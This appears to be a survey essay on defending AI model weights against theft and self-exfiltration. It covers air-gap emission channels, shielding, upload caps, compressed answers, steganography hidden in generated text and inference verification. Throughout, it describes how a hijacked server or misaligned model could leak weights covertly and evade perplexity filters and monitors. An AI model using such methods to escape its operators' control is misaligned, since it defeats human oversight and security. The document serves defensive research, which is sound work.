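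McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences. On GPT-4o mini, which resisted them unusually well, the results were as follows.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake packets kept the service fast but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or regarded constant timing as strong protection, but they chose fake packets instead because constant timing would slow the delivery of tokens.

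McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some others declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft added random-length text, which disguises sizes but does not change the timing. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the attacks then known probably no longer posed a practical risk.

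Later work found that traffic reveals more than the topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten freely available models. Their classifier used packet sizes, directions and times to identify the model with 97.7 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It was 76.7 percent accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. For teams of agents, it identified the type of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy, and a single agent's traffic still revealed some of this information. The test was easier than real surveillance because the classifier had seen examples from every model and task on its list.

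All these studies concern user privacy. They show that the timing and size of encrypted traffic leak information, but none shows weights leaking that way. The closest result is identifying which of ten models produced the traffic. That reveals at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while a weights file contains many billions of bits.

The studies also measured accidental patterns, whereas a hijacked server could deliberately produce patterns that a receiver knew to look for. Random padding would be a poor defence if the server added it, because the server could encode data in the supposedly random lengths. The gateway would have to add the padding instead.

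## Signals that cross an air gap

An air-gapped computer has no cable or radio connection to any outside network. Stricter setups also restrict removable storage. Militaries and governments protect secret systems this way, and an AI developer could do the same for a model that only its own staff use.

An air gap removes network channels, but the computer still draws power, warms up, makes sound and gives off radio waves from its rapidly switching clocks and voltage regulators. Software influences all of these. Heavy computation draws more current and heats the processor, which makes the fans speed up, and each use of memory slightly changes the radio waves. A program can therefore send data to anyone nearby with a suitable instrument by varying its own work.

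### Measured rates

Much of the published work comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which has sent data using fans, hard drives, indicator lights, heat and power lines. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) reports sending data by radio from a computer's memory chips at 1,000 bits per second.

Radio is the fastest kind of signal across an air gap. *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) reached 300,000 bits per second from ordinary memory, and 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete. The fastest earlier channel it listed, the light on a hard drive, reached 4,000. Two later attacks used video cables. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) achieved either 21,600 bits per second or a distance of 87.5 metres, but not both at once. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was faster than *BitJabber*, reaching 8.1 million bits per second at 20 metres. Its reported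 range of 208 metres comes from a separate test that recovered one complete packet.

Other signals are much slower. *PowerHammer* (2018) used the current a computer draws from the mains. *ODINI* (2018) used the magnetic field around a processor, which passes through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) produced sound from a screen, so removing the loudspeakers does not rule out signals sent by sound. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) switched the state of USB devices and read the result from a charging phone or a mouse.

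The table gives the best rate for each experiment and how long 1 TB of weights would take to send at that rate. Several of the distances for older experiments come from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

| Signal | Year | Distance | Bits per second | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a video cable (Zhang and colleagues) | 2026 | 20 m | 8,100,000 | 11 days |
| Radio from memory (Zhan and colleagues) | 2020 | under 3 m | 300,000 | 10 months |
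| Radio from a video cable (Sun and colleagues) | 2025 | up to 87.5 m at lower rates | 21,600 | 12 years |
| Keyboard lights (Guri's group) | 2019 | 9 m | 3,330 | 76 years |
| Mains current (*PowerHammer*) | 2018 | 2 m | 1,000 | 253 years |
| Magnetic field (*ODINI*) | 2018 | 1.5 m | 40 | 6,300 years |
| Ultrasound from loudspeakers (Hanspach and Goetz) | 2014 | 19.7 m | 20 | 12,700 years |
| USB device state (Choi and colleagues) | 2026 | within sight | 1 | 253,000 years |
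| Processor heat (Guri's group) | 2015 | 0.4 m | 0.002 | 114 million years |

The top rate is a peak, and transfers of actual files were slower. When Zhang and colleagues sent files over 10 metres, 10 MB took 41.6 seconds, or about 2 million bits per second. At that speed, 1 TB of weights would take 46 days to send, or three days if a thief first compressed them sixteenfold.

A 256-bit key takes 32 microseconds to send at the top rate and less than five minutes by any method in the table except heat, which takes 32 hours. COVID-bit, another of Guri's radio methods, could send a 4,096-bit encryption key in about four seconds at 1,000 bits per second, according to SecurityWeek. Ben-Gurion University's *COVID-bit* page gives its range as two metres or more.

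These rates are not upper limits. The rate that Zhang and colleagues could achieve rose from 1.8 to 8.1 million bits per second as they increased the receiver's sampling rate, and they expect faster-sampling equipment to do better still. The best published rate is now about 2,000 times what it was before 2020.

### What the experiments needed

All of these methods need software that is already running inside the air gap. The program that Zhang and colleagues used needs no administrator rights, only the ability to draw on a screen, while Choi and colleagues assume full control of the machine. A hijacked inference server could meet either requirement, as could an agent with permission to run code beside the weights. A model that can only write text would have much cruder control over a machine's memory or lights.

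The methods also need a receiver, usually within a few metres. Choi and colleagues' radio version worked with the antenna touching the USB cable. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch, which someone could wear into the room without arousing suspicion. Sun and colleagues made the cable's emissions readable by LoRa receivers, which many organisations already use to collect data from remote sensors. Such a receiver can forward what it picks up over the internet, so the attacker may not have to plant anything. Sun and colleagues add that the rules for building air-gapped networks focus on disconnecting the computers and do not yet cover wireless devices within the surrounding hundred metres or so.

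Laboratory conditions also helped these methods work. Yu, Fu and colleagues criticise most earlier work on radio signals from computer memory for assuming ideal electromagnetic surroundings and a fixed arrangement of sender and receiver. Several methods also depend on nobody noticing them. The USB method can trigger notifications on the computer or interrupt the device, and the video-cable methods work best when the user is away and the screen appears to be off.

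According to SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026), air-gap attacks outside the laboratory have often relied on USB drives.

### From one computer to a data centre

None of the experiments in the table measured a hall full of servers, so applying their results to an AI data centre requires judgement. Servers usually run without monitors, which would rule out the two video-cable methods and leave memory as the fastest tested source. A single machine would probably be hard to pick out, because the racks are metal, the fans are loud, and thousands of similar machines give off similar signals at once.

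The little evidence on whether nearby equipment hides a signal is less reassuring. When Zhang and colleagues placed three more working monitors within half a metre of the target, the share of bits received correctly fell only from 99.19 to 98.81 percent. Three monitors are a poor substitute for thousands of servers, but the result shows that similar equipment nearby does not automatically hide a signal.

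Splitting the file across machines would speed up the transfer here too. With 1,000 machines each leaking 300,000 bits per second, 1 TB would take about seven and a half hours. This is a best case for the attacker because it ignores interference between the machines' signals, which the receiver would have to separate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to assess the signals that could cross an air gap around a whole data centre. The post is one author's three-week literature survey, and it addresses a different problem, which is how inspectors can stop a data centre's owner from secretly moving data in or out. Many of the high rates it lists, such as 17 million bits per second by ultrasound through steel, depend on special hardware that the owner can hide in the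 racks. A model without human accomplices would have to use the parts already there. Of the signals those parts can produce, the author expects radio from standard components and signals in power lines to matter most.

### Shielding, filters and guards

Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley's work gives the capacity of a noisy channel as

C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second,

where B is the width of the band of frequencies the signal can use, S is the signal's power at the receiver and N is the power of the noise. Shielding and distance reduce S, a jammer increases N, and a filter reduces B. None of them makes C zero unless S or B is exactly zero.

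The formula also shows that a modest shield can cut the rate by much less than it weakens the signal. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise and B is 10,000 hertz, the capacity is about 66,600 bits per second. A shield that weakens the signal a hundredfold leaves 10,000 bits per second, or 15 percent of the original rate. Once the signal is well below the noise, each further tenfold reduction in the signal cuts the rate about tenfold.

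In tests cited by MIRI, enclosures built to a US National Security Agency (NSA) specification, NSA 94-106, weakened radio signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This is hard to achieve for an AI rack, which needs openings for air, thick power cables and many optical fibres. Shields on individual parts are weaker. Zhang and colleagues wrapped extra shielding around their video cable, but even with the most effective material, the receiver got 91 percent of the bits right. As a remedy, they prefer a video link that does not radiate, such as optical fibre.

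Slow magnetic signals pass through metal that blocks radio waves, but their low frequencies limit their bandwidth, and they fade within a metre or two. These limits adequately protect a file of several terabytes, but not a cryptographic key.

Power lines are harder to block because the racks need them. Filters block high frequencies but must pass the mains supply, and commercial ones typically also pass a band of some thousands of hertz above it. MIRI calculates that 64 power cables serving eight racks could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second in that band, depending on the noise. At the higher rate, 1 TB would take about three weeks. These rates are calculated from assumed noise levels, not measured. MIRI also suggests adding noise that the defender's own sensor can subtract, which would reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second.

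That design is meant to keep the total leak to a few thousand bits per second, with materials estimated to cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price. At 5,000 bits per second, 1 TB would take about 50 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take only a twentieth of a second.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts the requirements a developer would have to meet to resist the most capable states, the top level of RAND's scale. It calls for an air-gapped network in sealed rooms built to the US government's rules for secret facilities. The rooms must meet the NSA's TEMPEST emissions standards, with radio shielding and conditioned power, and no wireless equipment may enter. Machines that handle the weights go in racks that meet NSA 94-106.

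The draft's rules on people and software address the other conditions the experiments needed. Everyone must enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two cleared people must always be present, which makes it harder to bring in a receiver. Only tested and signed code may run on the machines with direct access to the weights, while experiments that an AI system writes run elsewhere on the network. The software rule may do more against self-exfiltration than the shielding, because it removes the program that would send the signal. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a kind of insider threat, though this version of the draft has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

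### Why measurement and proof both fall short

Engineers can test a shielded room by transmitting inside and listening outside. The test shows how much the room weakens the frequencies they tried, with the doors and cables as they were that day, but it cannot rule out the escape of any kind of signal whatsoever.

A device that shows no leakage in a passive test may still leak when someone directs electromagnetic signals at it. Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that doing so can expose leakage that would otherwise be infeasible to obtain, because common components such as amplifiers do not respond in proportion to the signals they receive.

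The seL4 proof has a related limit because its hardware model includes memory and registers but not the voltage on a wire or the heat of a chip. The proof therefore still holds even if a program signals by radio. Someone could add radio to the model, but they would then have to show that the real building matches it, and show this again after every repair.

The capacity formula holds for any encoding, including ones nobody has invented. If the operator knows a path's usable band, strongest possible signal and noise, they can calculate the maximum rate at which it can carry data. The operator still needs a complete list of paths, as in Lampson's scheme. A MIRI author argues that there are finitely many independent physical channels and that a defender can cover them all, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to report any missing channels.

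### One-way links

One way to close a return path is to use a data diode, a link built to carry data in only one direction. In the optical version, the sending end has a light source but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no light source. Software on the receiving side therefore cannot send anything back along the fibre.

An inference server could receive prompts through such a link. The network side could not learn over it when the server read a prompt or how long that took. Sethu found this timing leak hard to remove when two programs shared memory. But the sender never gets an acknowledgement, so it has to send extra data to allow for losses. The guarantee also covers only the fibre, and the equipment at both ends still draws power and radiates.

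RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility designed around data diodes, strict partitions and formally verified protocols. RAND considers the facility feasible with existing technology but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its software is fixed and connections and physical access are restricted.

Answers must still leave the server. The operator can send them through another diode that points outward, but that diode passes whatever the server puts into it. Although this link has no return path, an outsider who can submit prompts can use the next one to confirm what has arrived.

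Having a single outward link lets the operator concentrate its defences there. If someone has tampered with the transmitter, light in a fibre can carry extra data, for example in another colour or in its polarisation. MIRI suggests converting the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and generating fresh light from it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway that would erase such analogue signals, along with data hidden in timing and packet headers. Both would leave the bits of the answer intact because the customer needs them, so the operator's remaining physical control over outgoing data is to limit how many bits the link lets through.

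## Limits on outgoing data

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued for limiting outgoing data. Model weights are very large compared with most files that thieves want, such as emails or source code, and with the text a model sends its users. An operator who caps outgoing data at little more than that text requires can therefore slow the theft of the weights, even if the attacker has taken over every server behind the cap.

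A cap on outgoing data applies to every encoding, because the operator only has to count bits. A link limited to 100 GB a day can carry at most 100 GB of weights a day, however the sender encrypts, divides or disguises them. The same limit applies whether the sender is a thief, a hijacked server or the model itself.

Greenblatt, who does not claim to be a security expert, estimated about a 25 percent chance that such a cap could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. His estimate was 60 percent for the weaker claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence.

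### What the operator has to trust

The operator has to trust the device that counts outgoing data, but that device can be very simple. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Roy Rinberg suggests that a limiter needs fewer than 200 lines of code. The seL4 operating system kernel is more than 40 times as long. He suggests the limiter could also be a wire that cannot carry more data than the limit allows.

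Greenblatt would split the signal in the outgoing fibre and feed it to several independent counters, some of them built by an unusual manufacturing process in case standard chips contain a back door. The cable should also be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, so that some protection remains if the counters fail. The count has to include packet headers and administrators' traffic, since an attacker could also use those to send data out. Packet timing still needs the separate defences described earlier.

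The cap does not limit data that leaves by other routes, including the radio and power-line signals described earlier. Greenblatt imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls, a Faraday cage and a single entrance for people, power and cables. Nothing leaves except staff, whom guards search on the way out. Staff work in groups of five and watch the others in their group.

Some attacks remain possible even if all of this works. A 256-bit key is small enough to leak under any practical cap. An attacker who controls the servers can also run the model on them without the operator's monitoring. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, since the operator might eventually notice and could then cut the attacker off.

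### One day of delay

A daily cap on outgoing data delays theft of the weights by their size divided by the cap. The cap cannot be smaller than the amount of text the service has to deliver each day. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI's models produce about 1 TB of text per day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB, so a cap equal to that traffic would delay a thief by about one day.

The traffic estimate is rough. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day. If each token is 2 bytes and half of the tokens are output, that is 1 TB of output per day. Rinberg made the same assumptions but got 250 GB, apparently because of an arithmetic error, and then guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much, or 1 TB. Correcting the error would raise the estimate for OpenAI to 4 TB per day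 and cut the delay to only six hours. The 1 TB figure is still usable as a round number, because the delay shrinks in proportion as traffic grows.

Even a day is too short for most operators to respond. OpenAI took about two weeks to shut down the models behind the July 2026 breakout.

Greenblatt had hoped that all the text a model ever produced might take up less space than its weights. The operator could then cap the total instead of the daily rate, and the weights could never get out through the link. In Greenblatt's example, a future 100 TB model writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> tokens in total. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the model.

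Both assumptions now look too favourable for a public service. Kimi K3 takes up at most 5.6 TB, and the best lossless compression measured so far on ordinary chatbot conversations leaves about 1.4 bits per token. At that rate the books would take up 140 TB, enough space for 25 copies of Kimi K3. The stronger version could still work for a model that only the developer's own staff use, if most of its output stays in the building.

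### Compressing the answers

Compression lets the operator set a lower cap without sending customers less text. Greenblatt's method uses a second, weaker model that the operator can risk losing. One copy runs beside the strong model, and another runs on the far side of the capped connection. For each token of an answer, both copies compute the same probabilities from the text so far, and the inside machine sends just enough information to identify the token that the strong model produced.

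The technique, called arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the weak model assigned probability p. A token with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits, and one with probability 0.001 takes about 10 bits. Without compression, each takes about 16 bits. The customer still gets exactly the same answer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on real chatbot conversations. With Mistral-7B, a small public model, as the weak model, the answers shrank to 18 percent of their original size. The researchers then sorted the conversations by topic and trained adapters for ten of the topics. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that adjusts a model for a particular purpose. With the right adapter, the answers shrank to 9 percent. Software that chose the adapter from the prompt alone picked the right one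 only 55 percent of the time, but the answers still shrank to 10 percent because even the wrong adapters helped.

A less faithful method is to have the strong model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the answers to 3.9 percent of their original size, compared with 7.3 percent without the rewrite. Customers would get a terser answer than the original.

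The table shows how long a theft would take if the operator set the cap at exactly the level of the compressed traffic. The last column is for an adapter that a small team wants to keep secret.

| Treatment of answers | Remaining size | 1 TB model, 1 TB of text a day | 100 MB adapter, 1 GB of text a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Standard compression program (gzip) | 77% | 1.3 days | 3.1 hours |
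| Weak model | 18% | 5.6 days | 13 hours |
| Weak model with the right adapter | 9% | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Short rewrite, then weak model | 3.9% | 26 days | 2.6 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.4% | 250 days | 25 days |

Rinberg rounds the third and fourth rows down to 5 and 10 days. Even these figures depend on the two copies of the weak model computing identical probabilities. Hardware does not always produce identical results, and one small mismatch can make the rest of an answer unreadable.

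### Ten bits per answer

The last row of the table comes from a scheme in which the strong model sends no text. Rinberg and colleagues modelled it on the game Twenty Questions and tested it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku, a small model, and Claude Opus, a large one. A copy of Haiku outside the capped system drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The questions don't need to be sent, because a second copy of Haiku inside can produce the same draft and questions. Opus sends out its answers as ten bits, which the outside copy of Haiku uses to revise its draft.

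Some of the improvement might come from Haiku checking its own work, so the researchers also ran a version in which Haiku answered its own questions. In a third version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions. The table gives the share of problems Haiku went on to solve, out of those it had first got wrong and Opus could solve.

| Test | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
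| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Across all eight tests, Opus's answers changed the result by −4 to +9 percentage points compared with Haiku questioning itself. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question. Opus could also refer to the correct solution when it answered, which it could not do in real use. So there is little evidence yet that ten bits can transfer what the larger model knows.

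Asking 100 questions instead of ten barely helped, and the researchers think the problem is the quality of the questions. Haiku often checked each step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, or asked about a program's style instead of its bug. Yes-or-no questions are also poorly suited to some facts. For example, a model that cannot work out the square root of 17 will not get it to several decimal places by asking a few of them.

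Rinberg says the scheme is not ready for production, and that arithmetic coding could be used for answers it cannot handle. This fallback would determine most of the delay. If the scheme worked for half of all answers and the others shrank to 9 percent of their original size, the average would be 4.7 percent, and the delay would fall from 250 days to 21.

### Traffic and model sizes in 2026

Both of the 1 TB figures are probably too low by now. A commenter on Rinberg's post pointed out that Google processed about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and about 1,000 trillion in July. If a tenth of those were output, Google was sending about 7 TB of text a day by July. The commenter also cited 8.64 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT, which on the same assumption is about 1.7 TB of output a day.

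Models have grown too. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, from his company xAI, has 3 trillion weights (1.5 to 3 TB at 4 to 8 bits each) and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. The commenter concluded that in early 2026 a large company was probably sending 1 to 10 TB of text per day from each data centre and protecting a model of 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed. The upper traffic figure depends on Google's growth having continued at the same rate for eight months, and on a guess that Google has ten data centres. Traffic has probably risen since then. Kimi K3, at 1.4 to 5.6 TB, is within the range for models.

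With those ranges, a cap alone delays a theft by between 2.4 hours (for a 1 TB model and 10 TB of text a day) and 10 days (for a 10 TB model and 1 TB of text a day). Compressing the text to 9 percent of its original size raises the delay to between 27 hours and 111 days. The delay depends on the ratio of model size to daily text, so it shrinks each year for a company whose traffic grows faster than its models.

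Dividing the traffic among data centres slows an attacker who controls only some of them. Suppose a company sends 1 TB a day through ten data centres, each with a copy of a 1 TB model and a cap of 100 GB a day. An attacker who controls one data centre needs ten days to copy out the model, but one who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a day. The benefit depends on keeping the data centres separate enough that a break-in at one does not lead to break-ins at the others. Each additional copy of the weights is also another place to attack.

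### Would anyone notice?

The arithmetic holds only if a thief can use the whole cap. Another commenter objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, and replied that the cap gives the worst case, which is easy to scale. A thief who can use only a tenth of the cap, for example, needs ten times as long. The worst case still matters because a thief who can finish before anyone responds can use the whole cap without hiding the theft.

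The same commenter pointed out that a thief could also use spare capacity. Traffic varies, so the cap has to exceed the average. If a service sends 1 TB a day on average and the cap is 2 TB, a thief could send 1 TB a day without causing any requests to fail. Rinberg's answer is a standard method called token bucket rate limiting (these "tokens" are units of permission, not pieces of text). The link's allowance grows at a steady rate, and unused allowance accumulates up to a fixed maximum. The link can use this reserve in busy periods, but the total for the day stays close to the average rate.

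An operator can narrow the gap further by comparing the data leaving the building with the answers customers received, which can reveal extra traffic even when nothing fails. The thief would then have to create many fake customers or hide data inside real answers that still read normally, which leaves only a small part of the cap to use.

Thieves can compress the weights too. The sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved would cut the 11 days in the table to about 17 hours, or to less than three days if the operator already stored the weights at 4 bits each. Greenblatt also considered a thief who trains a smaller imitation of the model on the stolen servers and takes that instead, but thought the training would occupy too many chips for too long to go unnoticed.

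Greenblatt suggests that the operator make slow thefts harder to complete by regularly shuffling the model's artificial neurons, so that pieces of the weights file stolen on different days no longer fit together. Shuffling doesn't affect the model's answers as long as each neuron's connections move with it. The thief would have to undo each shuffle inside the data centre without attracting attention, or send much more data.

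### Small secrets and large outputs

A cap on outgoing data protects a file only if the file is much larger than the traffic the cap allows. Many organisations run a public model with a private adapter, so the adapter is the only secret. Adapters are commonly 10 to 200 MB. Based on about 20 colleagues in AI safety research, Rinberg estimated that such a team receives about 0.7 GB of output per day, mostly from programs and coding agents. At that rate, an adapter could be sent out in 20 minutes to seven hours.

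Agents weaken the size advantage because they write far more than a chatbot does, but much of this text can stay inside. If a model writes several attempts and picks the best, only the best needs to be sent, and users rarely need to see a model's intermediate reasoning. Prompts do not count towards the cap, and Rinberg's colleagues sent about 20 times as much text in as they got out. Greenblatt suggests storing the unsent text inside and having another AI system check it, since people outside could no longer review it. These measures do not help with pictures, speech or video, which take up far more space than text and which customers want in full.

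The company's own researchers are harder to accommodate, because they often need large amounts of output and sometimes the weights themselves. Greenblatt proposes keeping the weights in an inner data centre, with approved researchers working in an intermediate one next to it and customers connecting through an outer one. Each boundary has its own cap on outgoing data. The researchers can then have a generous allowance, but only if the operator trusts everything in the intermediate data centre.

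### What developers have adopted

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 security specialists for its study of how to protect weights and describes a "heated debate" about upload limits. Some called the limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The compression results weaken the objection about legitimate use, at least for text. RAND placed "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" at level 4 of its five-level scale, which is meant to resist many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups. At level 5, weights not in production use go on a completely isolated network.

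Anthropic capped the rate at which data can leave the systems where it stores weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its announcement called these limits "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, but Anthropic expected them to become so "over time". It gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders cannot calculate how much delay it provides.

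In the accompanying report, Anthropic called the cap one of the more experimental of its more than 100 new controls. To set it up, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect intrusions. Anthropic described the cap as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, if that becomes necessary. ASL-3 does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

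Anthropic now also treats theft of the weights by the model itself as a possible threat. It lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the routes to harm in its risk report of February 2026 and again in the April report on Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes weight security among the "blocking interventions" against misaligned models, along with sandboxes and classifiers.

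The draft standard for level 5 contains the most demanding version. Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that needs direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network within a single building, and have hardware limit the flow of data out of it. The limit is meant to hold even if every attempt to detect a theft fails. Operators would set the limit according to the size of the model, so that copying the weights out would take unacceptably long. They would also monitor the traffic for hidden data.

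Limiting outgoing data works, according to the draft, only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator must use other controls. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its best model for its own research, where this condition is easier to meet than in a public service. They suggest, for example, that the strongest model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

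Training is the main difficulty. Developers may want to train one model across several sites, which involves exchanging large amounts of data about the weights, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks under guard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible and list it as an open question. Weights could also leave on these disks, which the cap does not cover, so the operator would have to trust the encryption and the people carrying the disks.

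## Hidden messages in generated text

An upload limit has to let the model's answers through, and a thief can hide data inside them. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data is called steganography. Suppose the model itself is harmless, but an attacker has taken over the inference server and has an accomplice who poses as a customer. At many points in an answer, several tokens would do equally well, so the server can choose among them in a way that passes part of the weights file to the accomplice while the answer still reads normally.

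### How much an answer can hide

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with a story about two prison inmates. They plan an escape by letter, and a warden who reads every letter will punish them at the first sign of a secret message. For an AI company, the inmates correspond to the hijacked server and its accomplice, and the warden corresponds to the operator's monitoring.

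How much the inmates can hide depends on how unpredictable their letters normally are. Information theory measures this as entropy. If the possible values of a token have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits.

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 99 percent, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, and if only one token is possible, it is zero. Rinberg and colleagues restate the standard result that nobody can reliably recover a hidden message longer than the entropy of the text carrying it. To escape notice, a server leaking data must keep its text as predictable as honest text, so the entropy of honest answers limits how much it can leak.

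The best compression described earlier reduced ordinary chatbot conversation to about 1.4 bits per token, so its average entropy is no higher than that. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, could therefore hide at most about 90 GB a day, and a 1 TB model would take at least 11 days to leak. An upload limit equal to the size of the compressed traffic gives the same delay, because good compression leaves only the unpredictable part of the text.

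A server can come close to this limit without detection. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proved that undetectable steganography is possible on any sufficiently random channel if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The randomness condition is mild, because it only requires that no single version of a block of output has a probability of one half or more, and the sender can make the blocks as long as they like.

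A hiding scheme is "undetectable" if no efficient warden can distinguish honest texts from altered ones noticeably better than by guessing, even after studying as many honest texts as it likes and choosing the secret messages. Hopper and colleagues showed how to turn any efficient warden who could do this into a method of breaking the underlying cryptography. Knowing the hiding scheme does not help a warden who lacks the inmates' shared key. The scheme works, roughly, because well-encrypted data looks like random numbers, and honest text already contains random choices.

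The proof assumes that the sender can draw fresh samples of honest text on demand. Hopper and colleagues call this "the weakest point" of their constructions, since a person cannot write the same letter repeatedly without being influenced by earlier attempts. A language model can generate each sample independently, which makes a hijacked inference server an almost ideal sender. A defender also cannot rely on the cryptographic assumption being false, because Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) presented a nearly optimal protocol whose security does not depend on any unproven assumption.

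### Filters that read the text

Given these results, no practical filter that only reads the text can close the channel. Filters can still stop crude attempts, such as answers full of long strings of digits. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposed running a small language model over all outgoing data and blocking anything with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. If only 1 GB a day could leave unfiltered, copying out a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days.

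That calculation depended on Karvonen's view that disguising terabytes of data as natural language would be "extremely challenging", but this is not true for a server that has a language model. Karvonen later worked with Rinberg on a paper that describes perplexity filters as easy for a capable attacker to evade. Such a filter is still useful because it reduces the data an attacker can send in each token from the 16 bits that a raw token can carry towards the 1.4 bits that natural text can hide.

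Other statistical checks on text have the same weakness. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that secretly ran a cheaper, compressed copy of a model. They adjusted the copy's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, until its text was on average exactly as surprising as the original model's text. A detector based on average surprise then did little better than chance.

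Hopper and colleagues note that a more powerful warden could destroy the hidden data without detecting it by replacing each message with a freshly drawn one. Censors in the Second World War similarly deleted random sentences from innocent-looking letters. An AI company could regenerate every answer on a trusted server, but then it would not need the untrusted server.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

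If an honest answer involved no random choices, its entropy would be zero and the server could hide nothing in it. The operator can achieve this without making the model's answers less varied by taking the choice of random numbers away from the server.

Suppose the model gives the next token a 50 percent chance of being "red", 30 percent of being "blue" and 20 percent of being "green". One common method assigns "red" the range from 0 to 0.5, "blue" the range from 0.5 to 0.8, and "green" the range from 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces the number 0.62, the token has to be "blue". The popular serving program vLLM instead adds a pseudorandom number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so there too the seed leaves only one correct token.

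This applies Lampson's masking rule to text generation. The operator cannot write the answer in advance, but it can fix the weights, prompt, settings and seed, which together determine the answer. The server then does only the arithmetic, and a trusted machine can check the answer by repeating the arithmetic.

This check, known as inference verification, works as follows in the design by Rinberg and colleagues:

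1. A trusted random number generator, which the inference server cannot influence, supplies a seed for each request.
2. A gateway between the server and the internet logs the prompt, the seed, the version of the model and the answer. Nobody can alter the log without leaving evidence.
3. A secret random draw selects some of the logged answers for checking.
4. A separate verification server runs the same model on the prompt and the logged answer together, which gives the token probabilities at every position in the answer.
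5. At each position, the verification server uses the seed to compute the correct token and compares it with the one the customer received.
6. The operator combines the mismatches into a score and investigates if the score is too high.

The verification server uses the logged answer so that both servers choose each token after the same text. If it wrote its own answer from the beginning, one harmless difference would change everything after it. For example, an answer that starts "the cat sat beside" will continue differently from one that starts "the cat sat on". Using the logged answer also takes less computing time, because a model can process existing text all at once, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput it has when it writes one token at a time.

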